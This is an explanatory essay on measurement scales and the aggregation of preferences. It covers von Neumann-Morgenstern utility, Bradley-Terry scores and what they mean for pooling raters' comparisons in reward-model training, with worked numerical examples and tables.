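# Measurement scales for aggregating learned human preferences across individuals

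## What is a measurement scale, and why does aggregation depend on it?

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one ranking of the options, or into one objective for a system to pursue. Economists and philosophers have long studied it in connection with voting, public policy and the distribution of welfare. It now also matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because companies train language models on many people's judgements about which of two responses is better, and those people often disagree.

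A common way to aggregate preferences is to represent each person's preferences by numbers and combine them, for instance by adding. Whether the total means anything depends on the scale of the numbers, which determines which of their features reflect facts about the person and which come from an arbitrary choice of unit or zero point. The two scales that matter most for learned preferences are von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility, which economists construct from a person's choices between gambles, and the Bradley-Terry score, which a preference model learns from pairwise comparisons.

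### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a comparison between two options, in which a person prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them. Theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. In ethics, the numbers often represent how good an option is for the person, which can differ from how much the person wants it. The points about scales below apply to both interpretations.

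Many different sets of numbers can represent the same facts equally well. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares well-being with mass. Neither has one true number, just as grams and kilograms give different numbers for the same object's mass. Measurement theory studies how much the numbers can vary in this way. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide the work into two problems. The first is to show that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things measured, as "greater than" among numbers mirrors "heavier than" among objects on a balance. The second is to find out how far the numbers could change and still mirror those relations. A change that preserves the mirroring is called an admissible transformation. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky followed this plan in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), the most influential version of the theory.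 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, they define measurement as the construction of such mappings from empirical structures into numerical ones.

### Four types of scale

The classification of scales grew out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years, starting in 1932, and never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement takes several forms, which differ in the transformations that leave a scale fit for its purpose.

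On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) according to which mineral scratches which. They could relabel the hardest mineral 1,000 without losing any information, because any increasing transformation is admissible. The size of the step from 3 to 4 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with that of the step from 8 to 9.

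Celsius temperature is an interval scale. Its zero and unit are both conventions, and the admissible transformations have the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive. Multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, since the ratio changes on conversion to Fahrenheit. Conversion does preserve ratios of differences, so if the temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. Suppes and Zinnes list cardinal utility, the family to which vNM utility belongs, among the interval scales.

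Mass is measured on a ratio scale. Zero means no mass, so we can choose only the unit, and the admissible transformations are multiplications by a positive number. An object that is twice as heavy as another in pounds is therefore also twice as heavy in grams.

The less familiar difference scale, which Stevens did not include in 1946, has a fixed unit and a conventional zero, so one may add a constant to every number but may not multiply them by a constant. For example, an object's mass in grams is 1,000 times its mass in kilograms, so changing from kilograms to grams adds 3 to the base-ten logarithm of every object's mass and leaves the differences between these logarithms unchanged. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the general case, in which taking the logarithm of a ratio scale spreads it over all the real numbers and turns multiplication by a constant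 into addition of a constant. Likewise, changing the reference level for decibels shifts every reading by the same amount, so a sound that was 10 decibels above another stays 10 decibels above it. Bradley-Terry scores are also on a difference scale.

Numbers alone do not determine the type of a scale. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 might record the hardness of three minerals or their mass in grams. Suppes and Zinnes argue that one must also know the empirical relations that the numbers represent. The same is true of scores from a trained model. They have decimal places, as thermometer readings do, but one must know the procedure that produced them to determine whether their differences or ratios have any meaning.

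### Which claims are meaningful

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical claim meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. If today's maximum temperature is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, the ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8 and the ratio is 1.15. The claim that today's maximum was 1.10 times yesterday's is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the scale. Ratios of temperature differences are the same in both scales. If the maxima on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and it is still 0.95 times the second in Celsius.

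The test can allow addition on interval scales. Suppes and Zinnes show that it is meaningful to say January was warmer on average than February, even though an average involves a sum. Changing the temperature scale multiplies every reading by the same *a* and adds the same *b*, so the two averages keep their order. This argument holds only if all the days are measured on the same scale. When the numbers describe different people, each person may have a separate scale with its own *a* and *b*.

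Some authors do not treat the test as binding. Stevens conceded that psychologists regularly average ordinal data, which is strictly improper, and that the practice often gives useful results. Nebel's objection is more fundamental. If everyone's utility numbers double, the unit may have changed, or everyone may be twice as well off. Theories that use only the numbers cannot distinguish the two cases, so they must rank the options identically in both, and Nebel sees no reason why an ethical theory should have to. This is a serious objection to using the test to rule out ethical views, but it does not justify adding numbers from separate scales without an account of how the scales relate, as a case with two people shows.

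### Two people, two scales

Suppose Ann and Ben face a choice between X and Y. Ann's utility is 1 for X and 0 for Y, and Ben's is 0 for X and 2 for Y, so Y has the higher total, 2 to 1. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 3, X has the higher total, 3 to 2. If her utilities lie on an interval scale, the new numbers represent everything about her that the old ones did. The result therefore depends on the unit chosen for Ann's utilities, even though neither person has changed.

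Ann's and Ben's numbers lack unit comparability, which would let us compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's. If we had grounds for saying that Ben gains twice as much from Y as Ann gains from X, rescaling Ann's numbers alone would misrepresent that ratio. We could still multiply both people's numbers by 3, but the totals would be 3 and 6, so Y would still win.

Level comparability is a different matter. It obtains when one can say which of two people is worse off. Its importance depends on the rule of aggregation, and three rules will recur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines them as follows, with *w*ᵢ(*x*) for the well-being of person *i* in outcome *x*:

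- The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum *w*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*).
- A prioritarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum *g*(*w*₁(*x*)) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ(*x*)), where *g* is strictly increasing and strictly concave. The curve of *g* rises ever less steeply, so a gain of a given size counts for more the worse off its recipient is.
- Leximin ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, breaks a tie by the next worst off, and so on upwards.

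The table applies all three to Ann and Ben, with the square root as the prioritarian *g*. The last row adds 5 to both of Ben's numbers, which is admissible on interval and difference scales.

| Change | Ann (X, Y) | Ben (X, Y) | Utilitarian totals (X, Y) | Prioritarian totals (X, Y) | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 2: Y wins | 1, 1.41: Y wins | Y wins |
| Ann's numbers × 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 2: X wins | 1.73, 1.41: X wins | X wins |
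| Ben's numbers + 5 | 1, 0 | 5, 7 | 6, 7: Y wins | 3.24, 2.65: X wins | X wins |

Adding 5 to Ben's numbers raises both utilitarian totals by 5, so their order stays the same. The utilitarian rule therefore needs unit comparability but not level comparability, as long as the same people exist in both outcomes. The prioritarian and leximin rankings both reverse in the last row. Ben now appears to be the better-off person in both outcomes, so these rules give his gain from Y less priority, even though only the zero point of his scale has changed.

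Leximin does not need units. Suppose that everyone's well-being lies on one common ordinal scale, and that one outcome leaves two people at 0 and 9 while another leaves both at 4. Leximin ranks the second outcome higher, while the sum ranks the first higher, by 9 to 8. Taking the square root of every number preserves the order of people's levels, because it applies the same increasing transformation to everyone. The first outcome becomes 0 and 3, and the second becomes 2 and 2. Leximin still ranks the second higher, but now the sum does too, by 4 to 3. A prioritarian rule is the most demanding of the three, because it depends on both the sizes of gains and how well off the people who receive them are.

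Prioritarianism is a family of rules, because how much priority the worse off receive depends on *g*. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the idea with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent must choose between moving to the city, which leaves a healthy child at 20 and a sick child at 10, and moving to the suburbs, which leaves them at 25 and 9. The utilitarian rule selects the suburbs, by 34 to 30, and leximin selects the city. With the square root as *g*, the prioritarian rule selects the suburbs, as the utilitarian rule does, by 8 to 7.63. With a more sharply curved function, *g*(*w*) = −1/*w*, it narrowly selects the city, by −0.150 to −0.151. Each of these calculations treats the two children's numbers as lying on one scale, with the same unit and the same zero.

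Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 why it is hard to avoid such numbers and work from each person's ranking alone. As Nebel recounts the result, no rule that uses only individual rankings of three or more options can always yield an overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options solely by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen's diagnosis, which Nebel calls the most influential, was that rankings contain too little information. Anyone who accepts it has to say what further information there is, and later theorists answered with theorems about which aggregation rules remain meaningful on which scales.

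### Where the learned numbers come from

The numbers used to train language models are derived from people's comparisons of responses. Developers show a person a prompt and two candidate responses, and the person marks the better one. The developers collect many thousands of these comparisons from many people and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model altered to give a single number for each response. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The language model being trained then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to raise its average score, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the simplest arrangement, the developers fit one pooled reward model to everybody's comparisons,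 as if they all came from one person. Nobody writes down a number for Ann and a number for Ben, or decides how large her unit is relative to his. The raters have only said which of two responses is better, but the training procedure averages the resulting scores as though their differences had a definite size.

A response might score highly because people benefit greatly from it or because they choose it very regularly. What the scores measure affects whether it is legitimate to apply the utilitarian rule, a prioritarian rule or leximin to them at all.

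## What does von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measure?

A ranking of outcomes gives only an ordinal scale because it doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained an interval scale by also using a person's preferences between gambles. A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with one possible outcome.

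### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem applies to one person at a time and assumes that her preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for gambles as well as for outcomes. The other two apply to any gambles P, Q and R:

- Continuity: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, then she prefers some mixture of P and R to Q, provided the chance of P is high enough, and she prefers Q to some other mixture in which the chance of R is high enough.
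- Independence: if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a gamble that yields P with some probability and R otherwise to a gamble that yields Q with that same probability and R otherwise.

Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that a person would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of it in exchange for some improvement. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes this axiom as more a concession to the real number system than an intuition about rationality, though he finds some common sense in it. The usual defence of independence treats each mixture, of P with R or of Q with R, as a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines whether she gets R. If she does, it makes no difference whether the alternative was P or Q, so her choice should depend only on how she compares P with Q.

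If her preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome such that she prefers P to Q exactly when P has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ), where *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *x*₁, and so on. Any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. This is a positive affine transformation, which is the admissible transformation of an interval scale. Someone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she calculated expected utilities, whether or not she actually does.

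### Ann's scale

Suppose Ann prefers C to B and B to A. To find where B falls between A and C, we offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives either C or A, and we vary the chance of C. She takes B when that chance is 50%, takes the gamble when it is 95%, and is indifferent at 80%. Fishburn shows that the axioms guarantee exactly one probability at which she is indifferent. Economists call this procedure the standard gamble.

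We can choose the zero and unit, so let *u*(A) = 0 and *u*(C) = 1. Ann is indifferent between B and the gamble, so *u*(B) equals the gamble's expected utility, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The number 0.8 means that Ann is indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble with an 0.8 chance of C and a 0.2 chance of A. Equivalently, the utility gap between A and B is four times the gap between B and C. It does not mean that B is 80% as good as C. If we had set *u*(A) = 10 and *u*(C) = 60, then *u*(B) would have been 50, which is five sixths of 60, but the first gap would still have been four times the second. The number 0.8 is also not the probability that Ann would choose B over some other option.

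We can check the uniqueness claim in this small case. Suppose that the expected value of another function, *u*\*, also represents Ann's preferences. Her indifference requires *u*\*(B) = 0.8*u*\*(C) + 0.2*u*\*(A). If we write *b* for *u*\*(A) and *a* for *u*\*(C) − *u*\*(A), then *u*\*(B) = 0.8*a* + *b*. So *u*\* equals *au* + *b* for all three options.

Suppose that Ben ranks A, B and C as Ann does and is also indifferent at 80%. If we give him 0 for A and 1 for C, his utilities match hers. Yet the choice between A and C might matter enormously to Ben and hardly at all to Ann. Each of them weighed only their own outcomes, so we can't use their answers to compare Ann's gap between A and C with Ben's. We can therefore still change each person's scale separately, which is why Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, says that the sum of such utilities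 across a population is not well defined. Giving everybody 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best would produce a sum, but this convention doesn't follow from the theorem.

The zero is just as uninformative about levels. We assigned 0 to A on Ann's scale because it was the worst of her three options. If we added a worse option D and assigned 0 to D instead, A would get a positive number, although A itself would be unchanged.

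### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

Even for Ann alone, it is controversial whether the four-to-one ratio shows how strongly she prefers one option to another. In an older sense, "utility" meant the value of wealth to a person. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that this value rises ever more slowly as wealth increases, and that people should maximise its expected level when taking risks. Fishburn's example is a single bet with equal chances of winning $21,000 and losing $20,000. The average gain is $500, but someone who refuses may be acting prudently, because the money she might lose matters more to her than the money she might win.

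Bernoulli began with a function describing how much outcomes matter to a person whether or not she ever gambles, which Fishburn writes as *v*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences between gambles and derived *u* from them. Both theories use the same formula for expected utility, but the functions can differ and may require different questions to measure. One finds the midpoint between $0 and $100 on *v* by asking for the amount *x* at which a person's preference for $100 over *x* is as strong as her preference for *x* over nothing. Fishburn supposes that the answer is $40. One finds the midpoint on *u* by asking which certain amount is as good to her as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The axioms don't require this answer to be $40 too, so it could be $30.

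Ann's 0.8 has two possible explanations. Perhaps B lies four fifths of the way from A to C in strength of preference, and she is neutral toward risk. Or perhaps B lies only halfway, but she dislikes risk so much that she demands an 80% chance of C before she will give up a certain B. In either case she would answer every question about A, B and C the same way, so her vNM utilities would be the same.

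Those who read *u* as strength of preference can appeal to gambles with even chances. Suppose Ann prefers C to B and B to A, but refuses to give up B for an even chance of C or A. She would be as likely to gain the step from B to C as to lose the step from B to A, so her refusal suggests that the step between A and B matters more to her. More generally, suppose someone prefers an even chance of *w* or *z* to an even chance of *x* or *y*. Then ½*u*(*w*) + ½*u*(*z*) is greater than ½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*y*), and rearranging gives *u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*). *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) reports that many economists in the post-war debate took this to show that the person prefers *w* to *x* more than she prefers *y* to *z*.

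A more philosophical version of the case denies that there is a separate *v* for *u* to misrepresent. Operationalists hold that a concept has definite content only if some procedure measures it, and the standard gamble is such a procedure. Greaves thinks operationalism is too restrictive, but she gives a related argument when defending vNM utility as a measure of well-being. She compares strength of preference to the size of cubic packages. Everyone knows what it means for one package to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. "Twice as strong a preference" may be equally indeterminate. If so, adopting the gamble scale makes a vague expression precise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with temperature, which people could at first only order, and which acquired a definite scale as thermometry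 developed.

On the opposing side, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957 that a utility difference can get its meaning only from the interpretation of the axioms used to derive it. The vNM axioms concern preferences between gambles, not comparisons of preference strength. Baccelli and Mongin call this argument straightforward but powerful. They accept that utility differences may have some meaning in terms of attitudes to risk, but interpreting them as differences in strength of preference would require additional axioms, which would need their own defence.

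They also point out that *u* is unique only among functions that represent preferences by their expected value. For example, we can replace Ann's utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 with *e*⁰, *e*⁰·⁸ and *e*¹, or about 1, 2.23 and 2.72. If we rank gambles by the probability-weighted geometric mean of these new numbers, her ranking stays the same, but the step from A to B is now about 2.5 times the step from B to C instead of four times. Her preferences alone don't determine which ratio is correct. This objection is weaker than Luce and Raiffa's, because Baccelli and Mongin show that utilities built from direct comparisons of preference differences depend on a chosen format in much the same way.

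Daniel Ellsberg explained in 1954 how von Neumann and Morgenstern's use of "utility" departed from its older meaning. In the same year the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing their function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", as Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*. William Baumol's 1958 article described vNM utility as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", since it has the uniqueness of an interval scale but uses only simple preferences. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, said that one reason for writing was that misleading statements about the theory kept appearing.

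The operationalist defence would be stronger if gambles were the only behaviour from which one could infer strength of preference, but one might also infer it from exchanges of goods. In 1955 Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and may exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice would indicate which improvement she values more, without involving risk. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that such exchanges, unlike gambles, can support an interpretation in terms of preference differences. In 1965, however, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried the method.

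Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, defends a version of the mixture view in which utility combines a person's welfare with her attitude to risk in welfare. He argues that one can recover the welfare component from purely ordinal evidence, given some further working hypotheses. The difference between utility and welfare matters for aggregation. Suppose that moving from A to C would raise Ann's and Ben's welfare by the same amount, that B lies halfway between A and C in welfare for both, and that Ann is averse to risk in welfare while Ben is neutral. If *u*(A) is set to 0 and *u*(C) to 1 for each of them, *u*(B) might be 0.8 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Adding these utilities would credit Ann with the larger gain from moving from A to B, purely because she dislikes risk.

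Luce and Raiffa seem right about what the theorem establishes. One may still define "strength of preference" as a difference in vNM utility, but then 0.8 is no longer evidence of how strongly Ann prefers B to A in any other sense.

### Whether people's answers fit the scale

Both interpretations assume that a person's choices satisfy the axioms, so that there is a single *u* to interpret, but people's choices often violate the axioms. According to Fishburn, numerous studies have found systematic and predictable violations, and the economist Maurice Allais's work in the early 1950s did much to draw attention to them.

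Allais's best-known example involves two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, their first choice implies that 0.11*u*(100 million) is greater than 0.10*u*(500 million), and their second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices.

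Such inconsistencies directly affect the numbers that a standard gamble produces. In their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put two hypothetical choices to 95 people, with the sums in Israeli pounds:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Chose option 1 | Chose option 2 | What choosing the more popular option implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% | *u*(3,000) > 0.8 |
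| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% | *u*(3,000) < 0.8 |

The last column sets *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(4,000) = 1. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so independence requires people to choose the same prize both times. But at least 45% of the respondents must have chosen the more popular option in each case, which means they switched prizes. For these people, the measured utility of 3,000 was above 0.8 in one choice and below 0.8 in the other.

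Even a careful experiment may fail to settle whether expected utility describes people's choices. In 1957, Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried to measure utilities for sums measured in cents. They needed an event that their subjects considered exactly as likely to happen as not, but the subjects seemed to favour one side of a coin over the other, and odd over even numbers on a die. They eventually engraved a die with two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ, which seemed to solve the problem. They then derived utilities wherever they could, but Suppes later acknowledged that the data were inconclusive. Baccelli and Mongin explain that one difficulty was that the model allowed for errors in people's responses, and so also let through violations of the axioms.

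One can defend the axioms as standards for reasonable preferences and treat violations as mistakes that people would correct on reflection. Fishburn takes this normative use of the theory seriously, but notes that intelligent, well-informed people who violate the axioms may sometimes be rejecting them deliberately. A researcher who treats a violation as a mistake might point it out and ask the respondent to reconsider. The utilities would then represent the respondent's preferences after reconsidering, which may differ from her original ones.

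Developers who train language models on human comparisons have less opportunity to do this. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that the field relies on the vNM theorem to justify fitting a single number to each response, although essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold. Raters' preferences change during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the comparison, and can be intransitive when the responses are complex. Raters also compare responses directly and never choose between gambles, so their answers include nothing like Ann's 80%.

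## What does a Bradley-Terry score measure?

People often change their answers when they face the same choice again. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment in which Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices between gambles on three consecutive days. A significant share of the answers changed between days, even though participants could say they were indifferent. Most violations of the independence axiom came from people whose answers had changed.

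The Bradley-Terry model builds a scale from inconsistency in repeated choices. If Ann picks X over Y nine times in ten, the model puts X further above Y than if she picks X six times in ten. The vNM theorem starts from fixed preferences and does not use this inconsistency.

### From choice rates to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. Each option *i* has a score *r*ᵢ, and the probability that a person picks option *i* over option *j* is

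P(*i* over *j*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. This is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of picking *i*, a gap of 1 to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 5 to 99.3%. Solving the formula for the gap gives *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ = ln(P/(1 − P)), so a gap in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of picking one option over the other.

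Suppose Ann compares A with B and B with C many times, far enough apart that she doesn't just repeat her last answer. She picks B over A 73% of the time and C over B 88% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 and 7.3 to 1, and their natural logarithms are about 1 and 2. If we give A a score of 0, then B gets 1 and C gets 3. The gap of 3 between A and C implies that Ann should pick C over A 95% of the time. We can test this prediction because we didn't use any choices between A and C to find the scores. If she picked C over A only 80% of the time, no Bradley-Terry scores would fit all three rates.

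We can write the model equivalently as a ratio by defining the strength of an option as *s*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ), which gives P(*i* over *j*) = *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Ann's strengths are 1 for A, 2.7 for B and 20.1 for C, so her chance of picking C over B is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or 88%, as before. In 1959 Luce proposed a more general rule, in which the chance of picking an option from any set is proportional to its strength. Under this rule, Ann would pick C from all three options 84% of the time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) write in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the researchers who pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback justified the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of Luce's rule.

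Sun and colleagues call the strengths utilities, so the scores are logarithms of utilities. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the scores as utilities and the gaps between them as strength of preference. These conventions lead to different claims about Ann. The step from B to C is twice as large as the step from A to B in scores, but about ten times as large in strengths (17.4 against 1.7). Her choices fit both descriptions equally well, much as her choices between gambles fitted both formats that Baccelli and Mongin compared.

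### Where the formula comes from

Ann may waver because she has a stable utility for each option but misjudges it slightly on each occasion. If her utility from option *i* is *v*ᵢ, her impression of it on a given occasion is *v*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *ε*ᵢ is a random error. She picks whichever option seems better on that occasion. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that an error is below *t* is then exp(−exp(−*t*)).

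To find the chance that Ann picks *i*, suppose first that her impression of *i* equals *t*. She picks *i* if her impression of *j* is below *t*, which has probability exp(−exp(−(*t* − *v*ⱼ))). We multiply this by the probability density of her impression of *i* at *t* and integrate over all values of *t*. With the substitution *z* = exp(−*t*), and with *s*ᵢ now standing for exp(*v*ᵢ), the result is

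P(*i* over *j*) = ∫ *s*ᵢ exp(−*z*(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)) d*z* = *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ),

where *z* runs from 0 to infinity. This is the ratio form of the Bradley-Terry model.

If the errors follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution, the cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic function. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that model in 1927. Statisticians call it probit and the logistic version logit. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. They also show that the same formula follows from quite different assumptions, in which each annotator always answers the same way but annotators differ in their biases. A choice rate of 73% could therefore reflect one person answering inconsistently or different people disagreeing, and reward models usually pool the two.

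### The zero and the unit

Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). No other change does so if a chain of comparisons links every option to every other, as B links A to C. Suppose that two sets of scores, *r* and *r*\*, give the same probability for every pair Ann has compared. Then *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ = *r*\*ᵢ − *r*\*ⱼ for each of those pairs, so moving from *r* to *r*\* shifts both options in a pair by the same amount. Because the pairs are linked, the shift must be the same for all the options. If no chain links two groups of options, the zero of each group can be set separately.

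Multiplying the scores by a constant does change the probabilities. Doubling Ann's scores to 0, 2 and 6 would raise the model's probability that she picks B over A from 73% to 88%. This is why Bradley-Terry scores lie on a difference scale.

However, the unit of this scale is the size of Ann's errors. The derivation above used Gumbel errors of a standard size. If her errors are 1/η times that size, where η is her consistency parameter, her choice probabilities become 1/(1 + exp(−η(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ))). Her scores are then *r* = η*v*, plus an arbitrary constant. The table shows why we can't recover the size of her utilities from her scores unless we know η.

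| Utilities (A, B, C) | η | Scores (A, B, C) | B over A | C over B | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 0, 10, 30 | 0.1 | 0, 1, 3 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 62% | 73% | 82% |

In the first two rows, Ann's scores are the same even though the options matter ten times as much to her in the second. In the last row, her utilities are the same as in the first, but she chooses less consistently, perhaps because she is tired or distracted, and the gaps between her scores halve. The ratio between the gaps is the same in every row because η multiplies both gaps equally. If η is unknown but constant, Ann's scores therefore measure her utilities on an interval scale. Her choices alone do not separate η from utility, but response times or willingness to pay might help.

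Sun and colleagues encounter the same problem in studying how to improve the quality of preference data. They assume that two responses to a prompt have normally distributed utilities with standard deviation σ, and that an annotator has an ability β, which plays the role of η. The share of pairs that the annotator labels correctly then depends only on β multiplied by σ. An annotator with twice the ability, comparing responses half as varied, would produce labels of the same quality. More varied responses can therefore compensate for weaker annotators. But because high agreement with the true ranking can come from either an able annotator or widely varying responses, agreement alone doesn't show how much better one response is than another.

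Ann's Bradley-Terry scores also conflict with her vNM utilities if we read both as strength of preference. On the vNM scale, the step from A to B is four times as large as the step from B to C, but on the Bradley-Terry scale it is only half as large as the step from B to C. At least one of these ratios must differ from the ratio of her strengths of preference, even if both measurements are accurate. Ann may have demanded an 80% chance of C because she dislikes risk, or she may find it easier to compare B with C than A with B.

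### Is the scale ordinal or cardinal?

If Ann always made the same choice between any two options, her choices would show only how she ranks them. Suppose she picks B over A in all 20 comparisons. The usual way to fit the scores is to minimise the average of −ln P(chosen over rejected), which measures how badly the scores predict her choices. This average is 0.31 if B's score is 1 higher than A's, 0.007 if it is 5 higher and 0.00005 if it is 10 higher. A larger gap always fits better, so the fitted gap grows without limit. The same happens to the gap between B and C if she always picks C over B, so her choices don't show which gap is larger.

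The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak faced this difficulty when they tried to derive utility from choice probabilities. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), they consider someone who always picks 6 cents over 5 cents and always picks a large sum over nothing. If equal choice rates meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much to this person as the large sum, which they call "intuitively absurd". Their theory therefore excludes pairs in which a person always makes the same choice. They compare this exclusion to an old rule for measuring sensation, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never".

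When Ann does waver, we can infer more than an order from her choice rates. How much more depends on what we assume about the link function, which converts gaps in utility into choice probabilities. Davidson and Marschak assume only that a larger gap goes with a higher probability. Ann picks C over B more often than B over A, so the gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. If A is at 0 and C is at 1, B must lie between 0 and ½. The logistic function puts B at ⅓, but a link function that rises steeply for small gaps and then levels off could put it at 0.1 and still match all three of Ann's choice rates exactly.

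With enough options, one can locate B without choosing a link function. Suppose we find an option M such that Ann picks C over M exactly as often as she picks M over A. Then M is halfway between A and C on any scale where equal choice rates mean equal gaps. We can find the halfway points between A and M and between M and C in the same way, and continue until we have located B as precisely as we like. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a general version of this result in 1958. Ryan states his two conditions:

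- Solvability: if Ann picks *a* over *b* at least as often as some rate, and *a* over *c* at most as often, there is an option *e* such that she picks *a* over *e* at exactly that rate.
- The quadruple condition: Ann picks *a* over *b* at least as often as *c* over *d* if and only if she picks *a* over *c* at least as often as *b* over *d*.

The quadruple condition reflects the fact that *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*) rearranges to *u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*b*) − *u*(*d*). Ryan finds it less intuitively compelling than strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition that it implies. Strong stochastic transitivity requires Ann to pick C over A at least as often as she makes either of her other two choices, which means at least 88% of the time. If she picked C over A 90% of the time, some utility function and link function would fit her choices, but the Bradley-Terry model would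 not.

When Debreu's conditions hold, Ann's choice rates determine her utilities on an interval scale, without gambles or an assumed logistic curve. Debreu's theorem is the best argument for treating choice rates as cardinal evidence, but it requires an unbroken range of options and exact choice probabilities for all of them. With three options, or with a realistic number of comparisons, much of what we seem to learn about the sizes of the gaps between her utilities comes from the link function we assumed.

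Comparing logit with probit shows how much it supplies. The table gives the gap for each choice rate as a multiple of the gap for 73%.

| Choice rate | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

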